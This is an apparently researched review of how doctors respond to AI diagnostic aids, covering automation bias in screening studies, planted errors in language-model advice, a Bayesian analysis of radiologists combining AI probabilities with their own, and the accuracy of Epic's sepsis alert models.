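Taib and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having the same ten British screening readers examine 60 cases both with and without AI. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes and found that AI prompts changed where they looked only when the prompts were wrong. With ten readers,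 the size of the drop is uncertain, but this is good evidence that an unmarked image can lead a reader to miss a cancer they would otherwise have seen. *The message matters* summarises other experiments in which correct marks also reduced misses, but readers missed more cancers than they did with no software when it failed to mark a cancer or marked the wrong place.

A reader can inspect the patch that a false mark points to and reject it. But when the software fails to mark something, the reader can catch it only by searching the whole image as carefully as they would without the software, which would lose most of the time the software saves.

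False labels can be very persuasive too. In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

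| Radiologists' experience | Correct scores with correct suggestions | Correct scores with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Neither column shows how radiologists scored without a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. The very experienced radiologists did much better than the others when the suggestion was wrong, either because they resisted it or because they would have read those mammograms better anyway. Romeo and Conti add that the less experienced radiologists more often accepted a suggestion that was too high, while errors of omission were about equally common in all three groups.

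In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. Some scans contained a harmless feature that the AI had marked as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery that can burst). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and was 19 both times among very experienced readers.

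Experience therefore seems to protect doctors against false alarms, at least in a small study. Together with Dratsch's results, this suggests that experience protects them less against missed findings, which is a problem because missed findings are harder to notice.

A machine can also change doctors' confidence without changing their answers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the score, they gave a fairly even mix of reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A resident whose first score was wrong could therefore become more certain of it without looking at the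 images again.

### Doctors who could see the results

In all these experiments, the doctors could find out that the machine was wrong only by examining the case. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice its errors if they could see what happened to their patients.

In two experiments, physicians recruited online learned about a fictitious disease and an unproven drug. Each saw 60 patients, of whom an AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were actually unrelated to recovery or to the drug's effect. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with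 or without the drug.

| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug useless |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment choices made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. To discover that the labels were meaningless, a physician had to count only the treated patients. About 19 of the 27 treated in the first group and 12 of the 17 treated in the second would have recovered, which is about 70% in both.

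I am wary of calling this a plain failure to learn, and Vinas and colleagues accept that some deference could have been sensible.

The disease was new to the physicians, nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested, and medical training teaches doctors to follow an established classification unless they have a strong reason not to. The evidence against the labels was also fairly weak. With 27 and 17 treated patients, the observed recovery rates will often differ by 14 percentage points by chance even when the true rates are the same, so a physician who began by trusting the AI could reasonably still suspect a modest difference.

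Luck doesn't easily explain the physicians' error in the second experiment, where they rated a useless drug at 47 or more out of 100 for both groups of patients. But it is unclear whether the AI caused these high ratings, because people tend to credit a treatment when they use it often and most patients recover, and no group of physicians saw the patients without labels. We can attribute to the AI the difference between the two groups of patients, which was about 20 points in the ratings and 41 points in how often they got the drug.

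Physicians who were not enthusiastic about AI also followed the labels. In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was had a detectable effect on how they treated patients.

### Wrong advice in fluent prose

When a language model gives a wrong diagnosis, it also gives reasons for it. Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested how such advice affects physicians. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases.

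*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one such case. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The model suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and cited muscle test results that were not in the case.

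Physicians given accurate advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on each. Some of that drop comes from missing good advice rather than following bad advice, and the trial had no group working without a model to separate the two. The course wasn't enough to prevent the drop, but the trial had no untrained physicians, so it doesn't show whether the course helped.

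Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure and measured their accuracy with and without an image-based AI, rather than a language model. Bihorac reports that when the AI's predictions were systematically biased, the clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate than they were alone. This is some of the best evidence that bad advice can be worse than none, because the sample was large and the study compared biased advice with no advice.

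Doctors seem to follow advice from a machine about as readily as advice from a human expert. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians advice on chest X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice reduced accuracy about equally under either label. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report, describes a similar result in a randomised study of internal medicine faculty. The faculty rated AI consultation advice as highly as a specialist's and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates, whichever source they believed the advice came from.

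Doctors may have followed advice from both sources equally often because they judged it on its content, as we would want. They may also have been equally uncritical of both, and Gaube's results suggest that this is at least part of the explanation. Either way, telling doctors that advice comes from a machine is unlikely to make them check it.

### What two reviews say about causes and remedies

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research from healthcare and other fields when most aids were conventional software. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with AI or automated advice published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. Only 11 of the 35 were about healthcare. The two reviews agree on some causes and disagree on others:

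| Factor | Goddard and colleagues | Romeo and Conti |
|---|---|---|
| Professional experience | Protects, but not completely | Protects more than anything else, but not completely |
| Confidence in one's own judgement | Protects | Not enough on its own |
| Trust | A general tendency to trust matters most | Trust in the particular situation may matter more |
| Workload and time pressure | Make it worse | Make it worse |
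| Holding users accountable | A possible remedy | Little experimental support |

In Bond's experiment, confidence predicted accuracy for the cardiology fellows but not for the other physicians. A doctor who is confident but not skilled is no better at spotting the machine's mistakes than one who is less confident.

Knowing more about AI does not always help either. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 people to classify aircraft with an AI's help. Romeo and Conti report that people who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, people who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and only those who knew a lot relied on it about the right amount. If the same is true of doctors, a short course could move some of them from distrusting AI to trusting it too much. We can't check this with Qazi's trial, because everyone in it had taken the course.

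Experiments conflict on whether accountability reduces automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring decisions by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), reports that earlier flight simulations found less automation bias when people were responsible for their overall performance or accuracy. Working in a crew made no difference, but warning people about automation bias and encouraging them to verify the system helped. In Kupfer's own experiment with 93 people, stressing responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations. Telling them that the system could make mistakes made them check more, and those who checked more made better decisions.

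Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often raise trust without helping people spot errors, and that the best hope is to get users to check the machine's advice more. One way to encourage checking is to make users commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried this and two related methods with 199 people choosing ingredients for meals. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants liked them less.

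It is less clear that doctors benefit from recording their own judgement first. Bihorac describes a 2026 experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. Giving a language model the physician's diagnoses can also make its second opinion less independent. In a trial of 70 physicians by Everett and colleagues (2026), the model's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the exchanges analysed when it had been given the physician's list, and in 3% when it had not. The model may therefore repeat a physician's wrong diagnosis and appear to confirm it.

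Three of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review found no general tendency to follow the machine. Participants, who included police officers and mental health practitioners, accepted advice when it matched what they already believed and doubted it when it didn't. This is compatible with the experiments on doctors. A radiologist who is unsure about a mammogram has no firm belief that conflicts with the machine's suggestion, and so may accept it.

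### How often real machines are wrong

The main objection to these experiments is that their machines make far more mistakes than real ones. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases, and the altered advice was wrong in half of Qazi's. Suppose the aid in the invented example were wrong in 2% of cases instead of 10%. If doctors still lost 25 points of accuracy on those cases, they would make 5 extra mistakes per 1,000 patients but avoid 167 in the other cases.

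The objection is right about how much total harm to expect, but doctors might be less likely to catch mistakes when they are rare. A doctor who sees the machine fail in every third case has good reason to become suspicious. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to notice an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several things at once, and at the end of a shift.

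The objection also applies better to missed cancers than to false alarms. If 1,000 women are screened and 5 have cancer, an AI that catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women will miss one cancer and raise about 50 false alarms. Radiologists therefore get plenty of practice at rejecting false marks but very little at finding cancers the machine missed.

Test sets with a high proportion of cancers also distort readers' behaviour. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reading such a set without AI caught many more cancers, and raised many more false alarms, than the doctors who had originally screened the same women. With AI, their sensitivity fell by 7%, their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose by 28%, and they worked 38% faster. Some of the lost sensitivity in experiments like this may come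 from readers returning to their normal caution about recalling women rather than deferring to the AI.

The best field data on the older mammography software come from *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007), a study of 43 US facilities, 7 of which introduced the software. At those 7, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%, but the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. We would expect this if radiologists were acting on the software's false marks.

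*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with detection software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it, which would fit errors of omission.

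Neither study recorded which marks were wrong or what the radiologist thought before seeing them, so neither can show that following the software caused the errors. Women screened at facilities with the software may also have differed from women screened at facilities without it. The results are a poor guide to current systems, since radiologists in a large Swedish trial found more cancers when they used newer AI.

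The most direct evidence comes from electrocardiograms, because researchers could look up what doctors did after a machine made a mistake in actual practice. Bogun and colleagues (2004) checked the computer's diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in a hospital's records and found that about one in five was wrong, which is not far below the error rates in the experiments. *Black Box Warning* reports that doctors accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of these cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Some of those doctors might have misread the electrocardiogram on their own, as a third of Tsai's residents did, so we don't know how many patients would have avoided the drugs without the computer's diagnosis.

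## Do clinicians combine a machine's probability correctly with their own evidence?

In most experiments on wrong advice, the machine gave an answer that was plainly right or wrong. But a probability can do harm even when it is accurate. Suppose an AI gives each patient in a group a 40% chance of having a disease, and 40% of them have it. A radiologist who has already looked at the same X-ray may count the same shadow twice, once from the image and once from the AI's number, and make a less accurate estimate as a result.

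*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of how doctors combine a machine's probability with their own evidence. The researchers gave radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them, but the radiologists' average accuracy did not improve.

### AI and patient history, switched on and off

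The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients in Stanford's health system. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a neural network called CheXpert, used only the X-ray, so the history gave radiologists information that the AI lacked.

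For each possible finding, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present. Unless they had ruled the finding out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

Comparing the same person's readings with and without the AI is difficult, because a radiologist who remembers the AI's number can't give an unaided opinion later. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran three versions of the experiment, each with a different weakness:

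| Radiologists | Patients each | Procedure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | Read each patient once, 15 in each condition | No comparison on the same patient |
| 33 | 60 | Read each patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Might remember the AI's number |
| 35 | 50 | Read each patient without the AI, then with it | A second look might help by itself |

Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai set the reference standard by reading every X-ray with the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%.

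To prepare, the participants watched a video, read about the AI's past performance, studied 50 X-rays with its output and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before, and only 16% said afterwards that this one was inaccurate.

### More accurate than most radiologists, but no help on average

The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists'. A statistical model that combined the AI's output with a radiologist's unaided estimate reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates added information to the AI's output.

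When radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, or about 4 percentage points. But their estimates got no closer to the experts' verdicts. Without the AI or the history, their average error was 22.6 points. The AI increased it by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, and the history reduced it by 0.9 points. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

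Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. The AI helped when it gave a finding a probability below 20% and did harm when its probability was in the middle of the scale. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by the radiologists' unaided estimates, and found that the AI helped where the radiologists had been unsure and did harm where they had been confident that the finding was absent.

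Regression to the mean may explain part of the pattern in the radiologists' own estimates. Someone who gives an unusually low probability on one reading will tend to give a higher one on the next, with or without an AI. Since most patients don't have the finding, that increase would look like harm from the AI. Sorting the results by the AI's probability avoids this problem, because the AI gives the same output for an X-ray every time.

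Those results are hard to explain if radiologists combine evidence correctly. More information can't make a doctor who handles probabilities perfectly do worse on average, because the doctor can always ignore it.

### The updating equation

To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues used an equation that Grether introduced in 1980 to study errors in reasoning about probability. Let $q$ be the radiologist's own probability, $a$ the AI's output, and $p$ the radiologist's probability after seeing that output. Then

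$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b \cdot \ln\frac{P(a \mid \text{disease})}{P(a \mid \text{no disease})} + d \cdot \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The left side is the radiologist's log-odds after the advice. On the right, $d$ is the weight on the radiologist's own log-odds, which already include the base rate, and $b$ is the weight on the log-likelihood ratio of the AI's output.

If both weights are 1 and the likelihood ratio is correct, the equation is Bayes' theorem. If $b$ is smaller than $d$, the radiologist gives the AI's evidence less weight than their own, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. If $b$ is larger than $d$, they call it automation bias, whether or not the radiologist checked the image.

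The correct likelihood ratio depends on what the radiologist already knows. The radiologist needs to know how often the AI gives 40% to patients whose X-rays look like this one, both when they have the disease and when they don't. Using the rates for patients in general means treating the AI's evidence as independent of one's own, an error called signal dependence neglect.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted several versions of the equation to 11,420 pairs of estimates from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI. They used other radiologists' readings of the same X-rays to correct for chance variation in each person's estimates. The version that fit best, by a wide margin, had radiologists treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own. They gave their own evidence nearly full weight ($d = 0.88$) and the AI's about a quarter of the weight it would deserve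 if it really were independent ($b = 0.26$).

Here is an invented patient. The base rate is 20%, the radiologist's own estimate is 5%, and a well-calibrated AI gives 40%. The AI's log-odds are −0.405 and those of the base rate are −1.386. The difference, 0.981, is the AI's log-likelihood ratio if we ignore what the radiologist knows. The radiologist's own log-odds are −2.944, so the fitted rule gives

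$$0.26 \times 0.981 + 0.88 \times (-2.944) = -2.336,$$

which is a probability of 8.8%.

Now suppose that the AI's 40% comes entirely from a shadow that the radiologist has already noticed and explained as harmless. Among patients with a shadow like this, the AI might give 40% slightly less often to those with the disease than to those without it, because it tends to give those with the disease higher probabilities. The true log-likelihood ratio could then be −0.2, in which case the radiologist's estimate should fall from 5% to 4.1%, but the rule raises it to 8.8%.

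### Why double counting does harm and neglect alone does not

The same patient shows how differently the two mistakes behave:

| How the radiologist combines the evidence | $b$ | $d$ | AI's log-likelihood ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 4.1% |
| Underweights the AI but allows for the overlap | 0.26 | 1 | −0.2 | 4.8% |
| By the fitted rule | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.981 | 8.8% |
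| Gives the AI full weight and ignores the overlap | 1 | 1 | 0.981 | 12.3% |

A radiologist whose only error is to underweight the AI adjusts their own estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. If this partial adjustment crosses the threshold for action, the full adjustment would have crossed it too, so a perfect reasoner would also have changed any decision the radiologist changes. The radiologist fails to use some good advice, but makes no decision worse given the available evidence.

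Strictly, the guarantee holds only if $d$ is 1. A weight of 0.88 moves every estimate towards 50%, and in the example it would raise 5% to 7% even if the AI provided no information. Agarwal and colleagues consider 0.88 close enough to 1. The estimates of $d$ were 1.00 and 1.02 in the versions of the equation without signal dependence neglect.

Signal dependence neglect has no such guarantee, because it can make a radiologist update in the wrong direction. In the experiment, radiologists typically acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a missed finding, which implies a follow-up threshold of 33%. Suppose a radiologist's own estimate is 30%, the AI gives 60%, and the base rate is again 20%. Under the fitted rule, the radiologist moves to 43% and orders follow-up. If the AI's true log-likelihood ratio was −0.2, the correct probability was 26%, and the radiologist's initial decision not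 to order follow-up was right. Underweighting the AI reduces the error here, since a radiologist who gave it full weight would have reached 72%.

The radiologists' average estimates fit this account. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates. Both a perfect reasoner with the same information and someone whose only error was neglect would have lowered them on average.

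Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the unaided readings by what would happen if the radiologist treated the AI as independent. The table gives the change in error, in percentage points, when the AI was available. Negative numbers are improvements.

| If treated as independent, the AI's evidence points | Share of readings | Observed | Perfect reasoner | Neglect alone | Both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
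| The right way, and not too strongly | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −14.3 | −1.8 |
| The right way, but too strongly | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 | −6.0 | +2.3 |

Only the equation with both mistakes correctly predicts harm in the bottom row. It predicts the size of the effects much less well, and the equation with neglect alone comes closer for the top row. Regression to the mean may also explain some of the observed changes, because the sorting depends on the unaided estimates.

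To avoid signal dependence neglect, a radiologist would have to know how the AI behaves on X-rays that look a particular way to that radiologist. Nobody gave the radiologists that information, and ordinary accuracy figures don't contain it, so it would be unfair to call the neglect carelessness. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out the same lack of information in their own experiment. They told some participants how often an AI was right for each kind of case, but the participants could work out the correct probability from this only if they assumed independence.

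### Who should read the X-ray?

If radiologists keep making these mistakes, it may be better not to show them the AI's output for every patient. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best way to use the AI's probability of airspace opacity to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's output. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, counted a false alarm as about half as bad as a miss, and varied the dollar cost of a miss.

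When a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should take on more cases, up to 51%, and leave the AI those in which it is confident. Radiologists should decide most of their cases without seeing the AI's output. Even where that output improved their estimates, the AI alone did better.

Unaided radiologists made errors equivalent to 12.4 missed findings per 100 patients. The policy with the fewest errors improved on this. It also saved $4.90 per patient, because radiologists read only 51% of the cases.

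The result would be very different if radiologists combined the AI's probability with their own evidence perfectly. The share of cases that should go to a radiologist with the AI would rise steeply once a miss cost more than $100. Even at $10,000 per miss, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist's reading would not change the decision in those cases. The argument for having radiologists and the AI work separately therefore depends on mistakes in combining the evidence, which better training or a better display might correct.

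Hospitals could not easily apply the policy as it stands. It deals with one finding at a time, but if an AI rates a patient's heart as clearly normal and gives an uncertain result for the lungs, a radiologist still has to open the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues also assume that radiologists would read as before. A radiologist who knows that the clear cases have been removed might start to see disease more often in the rest. There are other ways to divide the work, including some in which the radiologist and the AI both read every image.

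### How far the results reach

CheXpert dates from 2019, and the radiologists saw only its probabilities, with no marks on the image to show where a problem might be. A stronger AI might have helped them even if they had made the same mistakes. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, analyse this mathematically for people who treat the AI's evidence as independent. The outcome depends on the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

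- With little overlap, even a weak AI helps.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm, but a sufficiently good one helps.
- With a lot of overlap, showing people the AI's output is never the best choice. They should work alone until the AI is better than they are, and then the AI should take over.

In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. This is a theoretical result, and nobody has measured which case applies to radiologists with current systems.

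The results also depend on the reference standard. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with five experts, who may be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues argue that they had no better option, because many chest findings have no definitive test and doctors order the existing tests only for some patients. But when they replaced the experts with the consensus of the other participants, the AI beat only 43 to 48% of radiologists, instead of 78%. Depending on the standard, the AI's average effect on the radiologists' error ranged from a 0.6-point reduction to a 1.9-point increase, and no alternative standard showed a large average benefit.

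The size of the automation neglect is uncertain because the headline estimates take the radiologists' stated probabilities literally. In one check, Agarwal and colleagues replaced each radiologist's estimate with a recalibrated one, based on how often the finding was present when that radiologist gave that number. The weights became almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist. The version of the model with signal dependence neglect (double counting) still fitted best, though all versions fitted much worse than before, so double counting is better supported than automation neglect.

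The log-odds equation may not be the best general description of how people use advice. Kovach and colleagues asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, then showed them an AI's verdict without a probability. The same kind of equation gave weights of 0.51 for the AI and 0.78 for the participants' own beliefs, which is automation neglect again, but other rules predicted the answers better. Participants left their estimates unchanged 79% of the time. They moved them furthest when the AI contradicted a confident belief, whereas the equation predicts only small changes in probability for people who start out nearly certain. The equation may fit radiologists better, who saw a probability. Agarwal and colleagues found that a more flexible equation put the radiologists' decision boundary in almost the same place.

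Finally, the radiologists had little time to get to know the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of its positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. Their neglect of the AI may have faded with experience. However, radiologists can agree with an AI more often without getting better at recognising when it only repeats what they have already seen, so we can't tell from the fall whether they combined the evidence any better.

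### Which radiologists benefit?

In Agarwal's experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better on the two main findings with the AI. If hospitals could identify these radiologists in advance, they could give the AI only to them.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined which radiologists benefited from AI assistance, using 140 of the same radiologists and all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI before did not predict who benefited. The group was varied enough to test these factors fairly. According to Nature Portfolio's *Reporting Summary* (2024), experience ranged from 1 to 45 years, and 73 of the 136 who answered the survey had used AI tools.

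Unaided skill did not reliably predict the benefit either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, they found no statistically significant relationship. They found a strong one when they deliberately used the same readings to measure both. This is a mistake because a radiologist who happened to do badly without the AI will seem both unskilled and greatly helped by it.

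The AI's own errors mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 points of the experts' average, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, it increased their error by 16.8 points. The AI's overestimates did more harm than underestimates of the same size, possibly because the radiologists already tended to overestimate. For the two main findings, their average estimate was 23%, while the experts judged only about 15% of cases positive.

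Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined whether radiologists know how accurate they are. Martin compared each of the 227 radiologists' average confidence with the share of their unaided judgements that were correct. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time but 98% confident on average has a gap of 8 points. Martin calls a small gap good calibration, but the gap is a cruder measure than calibration in the usual sense.

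Among equally accurate radiologists, those with smaller gaps gained more from the AI. A gap one standard deviation smaller went with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points in accuracy (p = 0.026), nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52 points, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists with the same gap, the less accurate ones gained more. The small average gain doesn't contradict Agarwal's result, because Martin counts right and wrong answers across all 15 findings.

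This makes sense, because someone who overrates their own judgement has less reason to listen to advice. But the evidence is fragile. The gap predicts nothing unless the analysis also accounts for accuracy. The relationship was also not statistically significant in several of Martin's checks, including one limited to the largest version of the experiment and one with a finer measure of calibration. Martin had also co-written the earlier study that suggested the idea, and did not preregister this analysis. The evidence isn't yet strong enough for a hospital to use the gap to choose who gets an AI.

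### Neglect and over-reliance in the same person

The fitted equation implies that the same radiologist can trust the machine too little in some cases and too much in others, even if their attitude toward it doesn't change.

The radiologist who went from 5% to 8.8% because the AI picked up a shadow they had already explained should have gone to 4.1%, so any increase was over-reliance. The next patient's X-ray leaves the same radiologist undecided, at 50%, and the AI gives 2%, based on details the radiologist couldn't interpret. The base rate is again 20%, but this time the AI's evidence is new, so the right answer is 7.5%. The fitted rule gives 34%, just above the typical threshold, so the radiologist relies too little on the AI and orders a needless follow-up.

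Telling this radiologist to trust the AI more would improve the estimate for the second patient but worsen it for the first. If the weight on the AI rose from 0.26 to 1, the second estimate would fall to the correct 7.5%, but the first would rise to 17%. If the radiologist ignored the AI, the first estimate would improve to 7%, but the second would go back to 50%. No single weight is right for both patients, because they differ in how much of the AI's evidence the radiologist already has.

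## What happens when a risk score becomes an alarm in the hospital record?

The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment saw the AI's probability, though they combined it badly with their own evidence. Clinicians on a hospital ward often see an alert instead of the probability. The electronic record calculates a risk score for every patient many times a day, and when the score passes a cutoff that someone at the hospital has chosen, an alert appears on the doctor's or nurse's screen.

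Alerts spare doctors from having to fetch a form, which is the main obstacle to using scores they have to look up. But an alert leaves out most of the information in the score. With a cutoff of 25, patients with scores of 26 and 90 trigger the same alert, and a patient with a score of 24 triggers none. A doctor who sees only the alert can't compare the patient's risk with an action threshold or tell how far the alert should move their own estimate.

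Hospitals use such alerts most prominently for sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Early antibiotics save lives, so an alarm that gave doctors a few hours' warning would be valuable. But the early signs, such as a fast pulse, are common in patients who don't have sepsis.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and a team at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than the figure Epic had reported, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

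At a cutoff of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases, or 33%, and missed 1,709. The other 6,128 alarms were false, about seven for each true one.

The model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of patients without it, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. An alarm therefore raised a patient's probability of sepsis from 7% to only 12%. Doctors were already treating many of the flagged patients who had sepsis. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and did not get antibiotics promptly, so about one alarm in 38 was for a patient the doctors might have been missing.

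Epic replied that a higher cutoff would suit attending physicians and nurses, Healthcare IT News reported. A higher cutoff would produce fewer false alarms, but it would raise the share of missed cases above two thirds.

A later Michigan analysis suggests why the model added so little. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% over the whole hospital stay to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares the model's performance before tests or treatment to a coin toss.

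The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. Machine and human evidence also overlapped in the chest X-ray experiment, but this is an extreme case. A doctor who became more worried because of the alarm would often have been counting their own suspicion twice.

### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of adding up fixed weights, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. It fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers compared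 the model with the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

A model can have a better AUC at one hospital than at another, yet a smaller share of its alarms there can be true. Wong and colleagues set the cutoff at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. It wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. But only 20% of the Cleveland alarms were true, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients.

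These figures count each patient once, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes and can raise the alarm repeatedly for the same patient. When Wong and colleagues counted individual scores, they found 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, explain why counting by patient makes the model look more accurate. For a patient who develops sepsis, researchers take the highest score in the eight hours before it begins and ignore any earlier false alarms. For a patient who doesn't, they take the highest score of the whole stay. But the median stay for patients without sepsis is under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with it, so there is less time for a false alarm. In three hospitals near Boston, the AUC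 was 0.86 when counted by patient and 0.62 by prediction. These hospitals used the version without local training, which may partly explain the low second figure.

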